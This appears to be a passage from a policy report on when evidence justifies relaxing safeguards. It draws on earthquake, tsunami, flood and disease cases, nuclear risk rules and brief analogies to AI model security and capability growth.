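The appeal court cleared all six experts in November 2014. A year later Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, made the acquittals of Barberi, Boschi, Gian Michele Calvi, Mauro Dolce, Claudio Eva and Giulio Selvaggi final (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*). It also upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015)). The appeal judges had cut his sentence to two years and suspended it, leaving him with no criminal record (Mackinnon 2014). The international label "scientists convicted for failing to predict an earthquake" therefore misdescribes both the charge, which concerned false reassurance, and the outcome.

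An accurate warning would not have required evacuating the whole city. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi calculated in 2010 that the probability was too low for a general evacuation to be worth its cost, and suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings. A family in an old stone house could have slept in the car at almost no expense, and a 1% risk might well have been enough reason to do so, but they needed to be told that the risk had risen. The international commission that the Italian government convened after the disaster recommended agreeing probability thresholds for alerts in advance, based on costs and benefits, and following social scientists' findings on public communication (Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*). Such thresholds make it harder for a spokesman to report "unlikely" as "no danger".

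### An estimate too uncertain to act on: Fukushima, 2002 to 2011

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres above the port's reference sea level. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The ground around the plant's four oldest reactors stood at 10 metres.

In July of the same year, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded in a long-term assessment that a tsunami-producing earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. TEPCO did not estimate what such an earthquake would do to the plant until 2008, when engineers at a subsidiary calculated a maximum tsunami height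 of 15.7 metres.

Staff presented the result in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. They had estimated that a sea wall would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter and to build no defences against the higher wave in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the area around the four reactors to between 11.5 and 15.5 metres. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

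TEPCO's executives had grounds for doubt. No historical record showed a large tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and the engineers' 2002 method did not assume one there. In 2003 the Headquarters itself graded its confidence in the location and probability as C, on a scale from A to D. But an uncertain estimate can also be too low, and the 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one in the calculation. TEPCO also had other evidence that 5.7 metres was too low. Late in 2008 it calculated a height of about 9 metres from research on a tsunami in the year 869. A tsunami of that height would not have reached the reactor buildings, but it would have swamped the seawater pumps, which stood at 4 metres.

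The executives could have estimated the expected loss from waiting. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 0.2% a year, or 0.8% over the four years a wall would have taken. A Tokyo court later put the company's losses at ¥13.3 trillion, so the expected loss over four years was around ¥100 billion, more than the likely cost of the wall. This estimate is too high, because not every earthquake of that size would have produced the maximum wave. If only one in ten did, the expected loss would be about ¥10 billion, too little to justify the wall but perhaps enough to justify watertight doors around the emergency generators and electrical equipment. A wall begun in July 2008 would also have been unfinished in March 2011, so the faster, cheaper measures mattered most.

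Japanese courts have mostly accepted that the estimate was too uncertain to create a legal duty. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of professional negligence, finding the 2002 assessment too unreliable to oblige them to shut the plant. The Tokyo High Court agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro in March 2025. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died by then.

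Shareholders initially won a civil case against four former executives. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the government's assessment reliable enough to act on and ordered the executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. The judges thought that making the main buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025, again because it considered the evidence insufficient.

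These judgments differ partly over which safeguard the evidence had to justify. Under the cost-loss rule, closing a nuclear plant requires much stronger evidence than fitting watertight doors. A decision maker who considers only the most expensive response can reject almost any warning as too uncertain.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled on a separate point, in a suit by residents who argued that the state should have ordered protection. It ruled three to one that the state was not liable, because a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought the regulator should also have required watertight buildings, whose protection depends less on predicting the wave correctly.

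The operator of another plant, Tokai No. 2, responded differently to an uncertain estimate. After Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami assessment in 2007, the operator raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through an unfinished section and disabled one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators, but the other two kept working and the plant cooled down safely. The threat was smaller than at Fukushima, which made the decision easier.

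The study Muto requested could have changed the decision, so asking for it was sensible. But TEPCO also needed some protection against the higher wave while the engineers worked, and they had not finished when the tsunami arrived.

### A falling flow and a late alert: Valencia, October 2024

Spain's weather agency, AEMET, issued a red warning, its highest level, for parts of Valencia province at 7.36 a.m. on 29 October 2024. Around 1 p.m. the regional president, Carlos Mazón, said the storm was moving towards the Cuenca mountains and should weaken in the rest of the region at about 6 p.m. His government attributed this to information from AEMET. However, AEMET had not withdrawn its red warning, so Mazón had at best described one path the storm was expected to take. He did not say what would happen if it stayed.

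The Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel, runs through several densely populated towns south of the city of Valencia. The Júcar river authority measured the flow upstream and reported it to the regional emergency centre. Around midday it was 264 cubic metres per second, and the centre issued a flood alert for the ravine. The flow then fell, and at 4.13 p.m. the authority reported 28.7 cubic metres per second. Firefighters sent to watch the ravine had left during the afternoon as the water went down.

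The authority's next email about the Poyo came two and a half hours later, at 6.43 p.m., and reported a flow of 1,686 cubic metres per second. Officials had meanwhile been worrying that the Forata dam, on another river, might fail. The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 8.11 p.m., when water already filled many streets. The alert told people to avoid travelling in the province but did not tell them to go upstairs. About 230 people died in the province, many of them on ground floors or in garages.

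The low reading at 4.13 p.m. was accurate, but a flow gauge records only rain that has already reached it, and extraordinary amounts were falling in the hills that afternoon. The weather station at Turís recorded 772 millimetres in 24 hours, more than many parts of Spain get in a year. An official who looked only at the ravine could have concluded that the danger had passed, but the rainfall and the red warning were good reasons to keep the firefighters there.

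Mazón's government blamed an "information blackout" by the river authority. The authority answered that its gauge readings were available online throughout. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the investigating judge in Catarroja, rejected the blackout argument. In her 2025 rulings she found that the regional government had enough information to act, that the alert was late and wrong in its content, and that many of the deaths were avoidable. In March 2025 she placed the region's former interior minister, Salomé Pradas, and Pradas's deputy, Emilio Argüeso, under formal investigation for negligent homicide. Pradas has argued that the alert was a matter for technical staff. Mazón announced his resignation in November 2025. An investigating judge's findings are provisional, and the case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

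The two and a half hours without an email could still have done harm, even though the judge criticised the regional government. An official in a crisis meeting may not see a number published on a website. The river authority could have telephoned as soon as the flow began to rise, and the emergency centre could have assigned someone to watch the readings.

### Questions to ask about a forecast

A reviewer who receives a single number should ask for the range behind it. By 2009 the Weather Service was plotting 57 possible crests for the Red River, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009). Yet Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, reported that the Service's daily forecasts still gave emergency managers only one expected level for each of the next four days. Those forecasts could be off by several feet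 and tended to be too low.

If the forecaster has no range, the reviewer can estimate one roughly from past errors, as could have been done at Grand Forks. The reviewer should find out how many past cases there are and whether anyone has left out a year with a large error. If the new forecast lies beyond anything the forecaster has measured before, the true range is probably wider than the record suggests, and a safeguard that works over many outcomes, such as a watertight door, is preferable to one that depends on an exact forecast.

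The reviewer also needs to know who summarized the forecast for the decision maker, and what they wanted from it. A simple test is to show the forecaster that summary and ask whether it follows from their own words. No seismologist could have approved the claim that small tremors made L'Aquila safer. Spokespeople who want to calm the public have a reason to leave out the unlikely outcome, so the forecaster should check their text before it goes out. The same test would catch a summary that keeps a number but drops the condition attached to it, as happened after the blizzard on the Red River.

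Finally, the reviewer can check whether anyone mistook a lack of warning signs for evidence of safety, by asking what observers would have seen by then if the danger were real. At L'Aquila they might have seen nothing unusual, because large earthquakes have no dependable warning sign. On the Poyo ravine in Valencia they would have seen a low flow until the rain from the hills arrived. In both cases the lack of warning signs was weak evidence of safety, and the decision to stop watching should have depended on the original cause for concern. In Valencia, that meant keeping someone at the ravine for as long as the red warning lasted.

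## Checking how fast a safeguard can be restored: malaria, tuberculosis and smallpox

Officials who doubt a forecast may still relax a safeguard because they expect to restore it if the forecast is wrong. In Delhi, the order to reopen a large Covid centre came only after the second wave had overwhelmed the city's hospitals.

Relying on restoration is safe only if restoration time is shorter than warning time. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of danger to serious harm. Restoration time starts at the same sign and has three parts, so the rule is

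detection + decision + rebuilding < warning time.

Somebody has to notice the sign, somebody has to decide to act, and staff have to get the safeguard working again.

### How much a danger grows in the meantime

If a danger doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) in the *R* days it takes to restore a safeguard. For example, suppose an epidemic doubles every 5 days, and a health agency needs a week to notice it, a week to decide and two weeks to reopen its testing centres. In those 28 days, the epidemic grows by a factor of 2^5.6, or about 48.

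Suppose the first detectable sign is 100 new infections a day and hospitals can cope with 1,000. Getting from 100 to 1,000 takes 3.3 doublings, so the warning time is about 17 days and the testing centres reopen 11 days too late. Saving five days at any of the three stages would halve the size of the epidemic when the centres reopen. If better surveillance let the agency detect the epidemic at 25 infections a day, it would gain two doublings, or ten days, which is almost enough to reopen the centres in time.

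AI capabilities grow more slowly than epidemics, but some AI safeguards take much longer to build. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a company postpones a security upgrade for its model weights until it sees a worrying result, and the upgrade then takes 12 months, the time horizon would at that rate grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)) before the upgrade is finished.

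That doubling time is fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A change of that size would make the growth over 12 months roughly eightfold to thirteenfold. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A company waiting for models to reach a particular time horizon might therefore be wrong about the date by four months.

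Each new infection in an epidemic is a harm or a risk of one, but an AI time horizon measures success at tasks, mostly in software, so a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times as much harm. Time horizons are also an uneven measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress may also carry over poorly to work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

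Harm also depends on who can use a model, what they want to do, whether they can get the materials, and how good the defences are. Harm may hardly change during a tenfold rise, or it may jump if models help attackers past an obstacle that had been stopping them. The calculation is still useful to the company because it shows how outdated today's safety tests will be when the upgrade is ready.

### Malaria: when control stops

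Insecticide sprayed inside houses can almost eliminate malaria from a district. But it does not change the climate, the breeding sites or the poor housing that let malaria spread, so cases tend to return to their old level once spraying stops. Low case numbers in a sprayed district are therefore weak evidence that it no longer needs spraying.

In *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Cohen, Smith and colleagues looked for every documented case of such a return. They searched medical databases and WHO records for reports in English, French or Spanish containing "malaria" and a variant of "resurgence" or "re-emergence", then checked the reports' references. They counted a resurgence only if control measures had reduced malaria and cases then rose for more than one year or season. From 927 records, they identified 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s.

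In the reports, weakened control programmes were a suggested cause of 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%), and more than half of those 68 involved a shortage of money. Many resurgences had several suggested causes. Conditions that made malaria spread more easily, such as migration or new irrigation, were a suggested cause of 44, and resistance to drugs or insecticides was a suggested cause of 24.

Sri Lanka had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946 and only 17 in 1963. The government stopped spraying in 1964, when there were 150 cases, and in 1969 there were 538,000. That is almost 12 doublings in five years, or one every five months on average. An epidemic that slow should leave time to react, but surveillance had also weakened, and people were moving around the country to farm and mine.

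A safeguard can also be too expensive to restart. In the western Kenyan highlands, three WHO-supported rounds of spraying cut the share of people infected with malaria to 2% or less. The local government had to take over the cost in 1957, but it equalled the district's entire health budget, so the government ended the programme. By 1959, malaria had risen strikingly. In Swaziland, the control programme shrank from 36 staff to seven during the 1960s because malaria no longer seemed a problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

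The 91% is weaker evidence of cause than it looks. The reports made 273 claims about why malaria had returned, and Cohen and colleagues found in-depth analysis behind only 45 of them. Weakened control was the cause given in 27 of those 45, which is still a majority but a smaller one. The reviewers also searched only for resurgences, so they cannot show how often a country weakened its control without one. They note that only four of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria later had a resurgence. That 8% does not measure the risk of stopping, since some of the other 46 may have kept up their precautions.

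Better evidence comes from places where control stopped and later resumed. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (2022) describes a study in Uganda in which malaria rose rapidly after spraying ended and came back under control when spraying restarted. A rise and a fall that both follow changes in spraying are harder to attribute to the weather than a single rise would be. The article adds that resurgence is not inevitable if a programme has greatly reduced the mosquitoes or improved access to treatment, and keeps those gains. An official who wants to stop spraying should therefore ask what else has changed since it began.

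### Tuberculosis in New York City: 14 years to a plan

The rate of new tuberculosis cases in the United States fell by an average of 5.8% a year between 1953 and 1984, according to Navin, McNabb and Crawford (2002), in *The Continued Threat of Tuberculosis*. If that trend had continued, the rate in 1992 would have been about 6 cases per 100,000 people. The actual rate was 10.5, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Continuing Challenge of Tuberculosis* (1993). Public health experts had called for a plan to eliminate the disease by the 1980s, but governments at every level cut their programmes, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Eliminating Tuberculosis*.

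The trend depended on the services that governments were cutting. Tuberculosis treatment takes at least six months, and patients usually feel better long before they are cured. Those who stop early can become infectious again, sometimes with bacteria that have become drug-resistant. Clinics therefore need staff to follow up with patients for months.

*The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (Reichman, 1991) traces the cuts in tuberculosis funding. The federal government spent more than $20 million on tuberculosis grants in 1969, then phased them out between 1970 and 1972 and replaced them with general grants that states could spend on other things. New York City spent $40 million a year on tuberculosis from 1968 to 1973, but only $23 million to $25 million in 1978, after a fiscal crisis. In 1979 New York State ended a contract that had paid for half of the city's programme.

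The number of tuberculosis patients in New York City nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, and the proportion with drug-resistant bacteria more than doubled, according to *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995). *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) reports that city officials recognised the need for action only in 1987 and had no clear plan until 1992. By 1994 cases had fallen by 21%. The city therefore took about nine years to recognise the need for action, five more to produce a clear plan and two more to reduce cases.

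The cuts help explain the slow detection. Early in the epidemic, the city did not routinely collect data on drug resistance, HIV infection, country of origin or whether patients had finished treatment. Many people wrongly assumed that tuberculosis was a problem of immigrants. Most specialist clinics had closed in the 1960s and 1970s, leaving diagnosis to general doctors who rarely saw the disease. In one hospital with an outbreak of resistant tuberculosis, the median wait for laboratory results was 15 weeks, largely because the bacteria grow slowly.

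The rebuilt programme relied on directly observed therapy, in which health workers watch patients take their pills. Enrolment rose from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300 between 1992 and 1994. Cases resistant to the two main drugs fell from 441 in 1992 to 24 in 2001, according to New York City's health department.

Hayward and Coker write that the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion by 1995. This sum does not prove that the cuts lost money, although advocates of public health spending often cite it. Annual spending fell by about $80 million, in 1995 prices, between 1973 and 1978. If it then stayed level, the city saved about $1.1 billion from 1978 to 1991, roughly what the epidemic cost. The comparison leaves out the people who fell ill or died, and those who caught resistant strains. It also treats the programme as a single item, although the city could have kept follow-up for the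 patients most likely to stop treatment and still saved money elsewhere.

### How much of the epidemic the cuts caused

HIV weakens the immune system and makes a person infected with tuberculosis far more likely to fall ill. Early in New York's epidemic, at least 38% of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis also had HIV. Brudney and Dobkin (1991), in *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City*, followed 224 patients admitted to a public hospital in Harlem in 1988. Half had HIV or a related illness, and 68% were homeless or had unstable housing. Of the 178 discharged while still on treatment, 89% were lost to follow-up before completing it. Dropout was more likely among homeless patients and among patients without AIDS, so HIV does not explain the poor follow-up.

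Experts disagree about how much the funding cuts contributed to the resurgence of tuberculosis. A 2000 Institute of Medicine report, quoted in a CDC summary, called the decay of public health services "without question the major reason" for the national resurgence. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* (2020) lists funding cuts alongside HIV, immigration and poor infection control, without ranking them.

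The best evidence comes from the recovery. Between 1992 and 1994, New York's tuberculosis cases fell by more than 20% among homeless people and among people with HIV, although homelessness and HIV both persisted and effective combinations of HIV drugs were not yet available. Meanwhile, cases rose among elderly and foreign-born people, who had probably been infected many years earlier. Better treatment and infection control could therefore stop new transmission even in the groups at highest risk, but could do little about old infections. Foreign-born patients made up about 28% of the city's cases in 1993–94, and keeping the services intact would have prevented only some of these.

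San Francisco's record suggests that poor follow-up was not the only cause of high tuberculosis rates. The city reported in the late 1980s that more than 94% of patients completed treatment, yet it had 46.0 cases per 100,000 people in 1991, close to New York's 50.3.

It may be impossible to assign each cause a share, because the causes multiplied each other. Suppose that with good services and no HIV, each patient leads to 0.6 further cases, so the disease dies out. If either HIV or poor services alone raises that number by half, to 0.9, the disease still declines. Together they raise it to 1.35, and the disease spreads. In this example, HIV and the cuts both caused the epidemic, since removing either would have prevented it. A planner in the 1970s could not have foreseen HIV, but could have known that a city with weak services would cope badly with anything that helped tuberculosis spread.

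### Smallpox: a safeguard that governments could drop

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox* (2017). The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. Governments then ended routine vaccination, which had killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, and natural smallpox has not returned.

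The biology of smallpox made relaxing this safeguard unusually safe. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (2020) explains that the virus infects only humans, so animals could not reintroduce it, and that it does not stay dormant in people who have recovered. The rash was easy to recognise, so health workers could detect cases quickly, isolate the patient and vaccinate everyone nearby. The vaccine was easy to make and protected people after a single dose. Tuberculosis, by contrast, can stay dormant for decades, and most people infected with polio are not paralysed.

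WHO also checked that the virus had gone. *Smallpox* (2021) reports that international commissions visited 79 countries and investigators collected 17,000 specimens. In India in 1977, national surveyors looked for the facial scars that smallpox leaves. They found none among 271,897 preschool children but found 38 scarred children among 224,297 of school age, which shows that they could recognise old cases. The absence of scars among the younger children was therefore strong evidence that transmission had stopped.

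Laboratories still held the smallpox virus when the commission certified eradication, and the commission recommended that WHO keep enough vaccine for 200 million people in case the disease returned. The number of laboratories with the virus fell from 76 to six by May 1980 and is now two. WHO later shrank its vaccine reserve, but countries including the United States built up large stocks of their own.

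The smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related virus that infects both animals and people, so ending vaccination left more people susceptible to it. Anne Rimoin and colleagues reported in 2010 that mpox had become about 20 times as common in part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo as it had been in the 1980s. In 2022 it spread to more than 100 countries. The loss of immunity was probably one of several causes. This does not make the 1980 decision a mistake, because health agencies can vaccinate the people most exposed to mpox without vaccinating every child in the world. But anyone closing a programme should check what else it protects against.

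### Keeping the parts that are slow to rebuild

Safeguards usually have several parts, and some take far longer to restore than others. A government can issue new rules in a day, but training a tuberculosis nurse or reopening a vaccine factory takes much longer. Polio agencies ran short of type 2 vaccine after 2016 partly because manufacturers had stopped making it in bulk. It therefore makes sense to keep the parts that are slow to restore and relax the others first.

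| Safeguard | Slow to rebuild, so keep | Quicker to restore, so relax first |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria control | Case detection, trained spraying teams, insecticide supply | Routine spraying where local transmission has stopped |
| Tuberculosis control | Specialist staff, laboratories, patient follow-up | Routine testing of low-risk groups |
| Smallpox vaccination | Vaccine stocks, manufacturing, laboratories that can identify the virus | Routine vaccination |
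| Controls on an AI model | Security for the weights, evaluation staff, monitoring systems | Limits on use through the company's own servers |

The benefit can be large. If the health agency in the earlier example keeps its testing staff and needs 13 days instead of 28, the epidemic grows sixfold instead of 48-fold. If the AI company completes most of its security upgrade in advance and needs only three more months to finish it, the capability measure grows 1.8-fold instead of tenfold. The last row of the table does not apply to a company that has published its model's weights.

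Sometimes the part that is slowest to restore is also expensive, as spraying was for the Kenyan district. Planners should then calculate the stand-down threshold for that part alone, using its cost and the harm that a slower restoration would allow. Idle capacity can also decay. After Mauritius eliminated malaria, it stopped regular testing and reduced mosquito control, and the disease returned after a natural disaster. Teams that rarely see a real case need regular, timed exercises.

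The time taken to decide is often the easiest part to shorten. New York took five years to go from recognising its tuberculosis problem to carrying out a plan, a delay it could have avoided without any new clinic or drug. Officials can agree on a trigger beforehand, give a named person the authority to act on it, and set aside the money. They should cut surveillance last, because without it nobody will know that the trigger has occurred.

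## How much evidence other fields require before relaxing a safeguard

Triggers and trained staff limit the damage from relaxing a safeguard by mistake, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence for relaxing it is good enough. Epidemiologists, nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and British safety inspectors all have written rules for making that judgment. Their evidence is often a null result, such as a long period without an accident, so this section starts with what such a record can prove.

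### What a clean record proves

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a death. The death rate could still be 1%, because a surgeon with that rate has a 37% chance of getting through 100 operations without losing a patient. In general, if each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

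(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the death rate after 100 operations without a death is about 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons apply the rule when they read reports of zero complications in groups of more than 30 patients.

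Supporting the claim that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 47,000. The rule also applies to periods of time, so thirty years without a flood are compatible with a flood risk of up to 10% a year.

The trials provide weaker evidence if they are not independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials come from 100 machines, each tested 300 times, and a faulty machine fails every time. There are then only 100 independent results, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.01%. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between trials on the same machine makes the 30,000 trials equivalent to roughly 970 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 0.3%.

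The trials must also resemble real use. Trials that cover only the conditions found in 99% of real use provide no evidence about the other 1%. A machine that always failed in the untested 1% would have an overall failure rate of 1%, a hundred times the bound, and more testing of the same kind would never reveal it.

An upper bound is also the wrong value for *p* in the cost-loss rule, which requires the decision maker's actual probability. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect a rate of about 1/*n* after *n* clean trials, a third of the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious upper bounds in later decision calculations can backfire. For example, a new operation with no deaths in 30 patients has an upper bound of about 10%, so a hospital that compares this bound with the 2% death rate of an established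 operation will reject the new one, even if it is probably safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying bounds increases the distortion. If two independent barriers each have a bound three times the expected failure rate, the product is nine times too high.

The bound is more useful as a standard of proof. It stops someone with 50 clean trials from claiming that the rate is zero, and it shows how much testing a claim would need. But the starting assumption matters too. Surgeons who know that similar operations kill one patient in 20 shouldn't start by assuming that every death rate is equally likely.

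### Ebola: 42 days without a case

During an Ebola outbreak, health workers isolate patients, trace their contacts and supervise burials. WHO's guidance lets a country declare an outbreak over if it detects no new cases for 42 days after the last possible exposure to a recorded patient. In practice, officials start counting when the last patient recovers or dies. WHO set the wait at twice the longest expected incubation period (the time from infection to symptoms), which is 21 days, to leave a margin.

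The rule assumes that health workers have found every patient and that people who recover are no longer infectious. Liberia met the 42-day requirement on 9 May 2015, after 10,675 cases and 4,809 deaths, according to *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*. At the end of June, a test on the body of a 17-year-old boy showed that he had died of Ebola, and several of his contacts also had the disease. Liberia declared that outbreak over in September, but found more cases in November and the following spring. Sierra Leone and Guinea also had new cases after first declaring their outbreaks over.

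Genetic evidence linked the June cases to the earlier Liberian epidemic. Investigators suspected that the virus had persisted in a survivor, as it can for many months in semen and some other parts of the body. Waiting another 42 days would not have ruled this out, and the number of survivors mattered more. Nearly 5,900 of Liberia's recorded patients had survived. If each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a new chain of infection, the chance of at least one new chain would be about 95%. After an outbreak of eight cases, that chance would be at most 0.4%.

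Liberia's declaration was therefore a poor forecast, but it did limited harm because surveillance continued. Health workers were still testing the dead, so they discovered the boy's infection and stopped the new outbreak after a handful of cases.

Epidemiologists can now calculate the risk of further cases directly. Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, start with how many people a patient typically infects and how long it takes for those people to develop symptoms. If health workers know who infected whom, the chance that the outbreak is over is the product, over all recorded patients, of

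[1 − *q* × *S*(*t*)]^(*k* + *a*).

Here *t* is the number of days since the patient's symptoms began, *S*(*t*) is the share of onward infections in which symptoms begin more than *t* days after the patient's, and *a* is the number of people the patient is already known to have infected. The constant *k* describes how unevenly the disease spreads; when it is low, a few patients cause most infections. The term *q* equals *R*/(*R* + *k*), where *R* is the average number of people each patient infects. Hart and colleagues set *R* at 0.95 and *k* at 0.18, so *q* is 0.84. They assume that the gap between a patient's first symptoms and those of someone they infect averages 15.3 days, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

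For a single patient who is not known to have infected anybody, the formula gives these results.

| Days since symptoms began | Onward infections still to appear, *S*(*t*) | Risk of another case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 28% |
| 21 | 23% | 3.7% |
| 42 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

If the patient is known to have infected three other people, the risk from that patient at 42 days is 3.9%, because somebody who has already infected several people is more likely to infect others.

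In *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, Hart and colleagues estimated how likely another case was when officials declared the end of two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The risk was 0.12% for an outbreak of eight cases in 2017 and 0.01% for one of 130 cases in 2020. With a threshold of 1%, officials could have declared the outbreaks over 12 and 23 days earlier, respectively. The paper leaves policymakers to choose the threshold according to how much risk they will accept.

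But Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, conclude that 42 days is too short. They propose a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last detected patient's symptoms began, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance. The two groups disagree largely because Djaafara and colleagues allow for unreported cases, while Hart and colleagues assume there are none. By the same formula, an unrecorded patient whose symptoms began ten days ago has a 14% chance of infecting somebody else. Even a 2% chance that such a patient exists adds more risk than the recorded patient in the table does after 42 days. An early declaration is therefore reasonable where health workers have traced nearly every contact, but not where they keep finding patients whom nobody was following. A fixed 42-day rule treats both places alike,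 as *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* points out.

### Nuclear power: limits on added risk

Nuclear engineers cannot rely on accident-free records, because the accidents they most want to prevent are too rare. To support a claim that the meltdown rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, they would need 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world's commercial reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

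Engineers estimate the chance of each step towards an accident, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 50 years, both backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 outages, and operators then fail to restore power in time in one of every ten such cases. That sequence would damage the reactor core about once in 500,000 years. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core gives the plant's core damage frequency.

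Operators often want to use such models to justify a change, for example to test a pump less often or keep a generator out of service for longer during repairs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges these requests using Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The operator has to justify its methods and data, and the change should satisfy five principles:

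1. It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It preserves defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that do not all depend on one another.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

For the fourth principle, the NRC sets limits on added core damage and on large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

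| Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Added large early release frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers the change, usually without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if the totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for releases |
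| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A change must satisfy both sets of limits. The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate and reviews a request more closely the nearer it comes to one. The NRC also expects operators to track cumulative risk. Otherwise, an operator could make 20 changes that each raised the risk by 0.9 in a million, for a total increase of 18 in a million, which is more than the NRC would normally consider in a single request.

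The NRC acknowledges that it could have let operators remove any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and cost more than its benefits justified. It decided against this because the models are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Defence in depth addresses the same concerns, since it can protect against failures that nobody thought to include in the models. For similar reasons, the NRC is wary of operators replacing equipment with procedures. An operator may combine several changes so that improvements offset increases in risk, but may not use a lower risk from rare events to offset a higher risk from fairly common ones.

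Meltdowns are too rare to show whether the change was safe. By the rule of three, it would take about three million reactor-years without a meltdown to confirm that the change had added less than one in a million per year to the risk. Operators can instead monitor failures that are common enough to count, such as a pump failing to start. If the risk model assumed one failure in 1,000 starts and the pump fails three times in 200, the operator has strong evidence, long before an accident, that the justification for the change was wrong.

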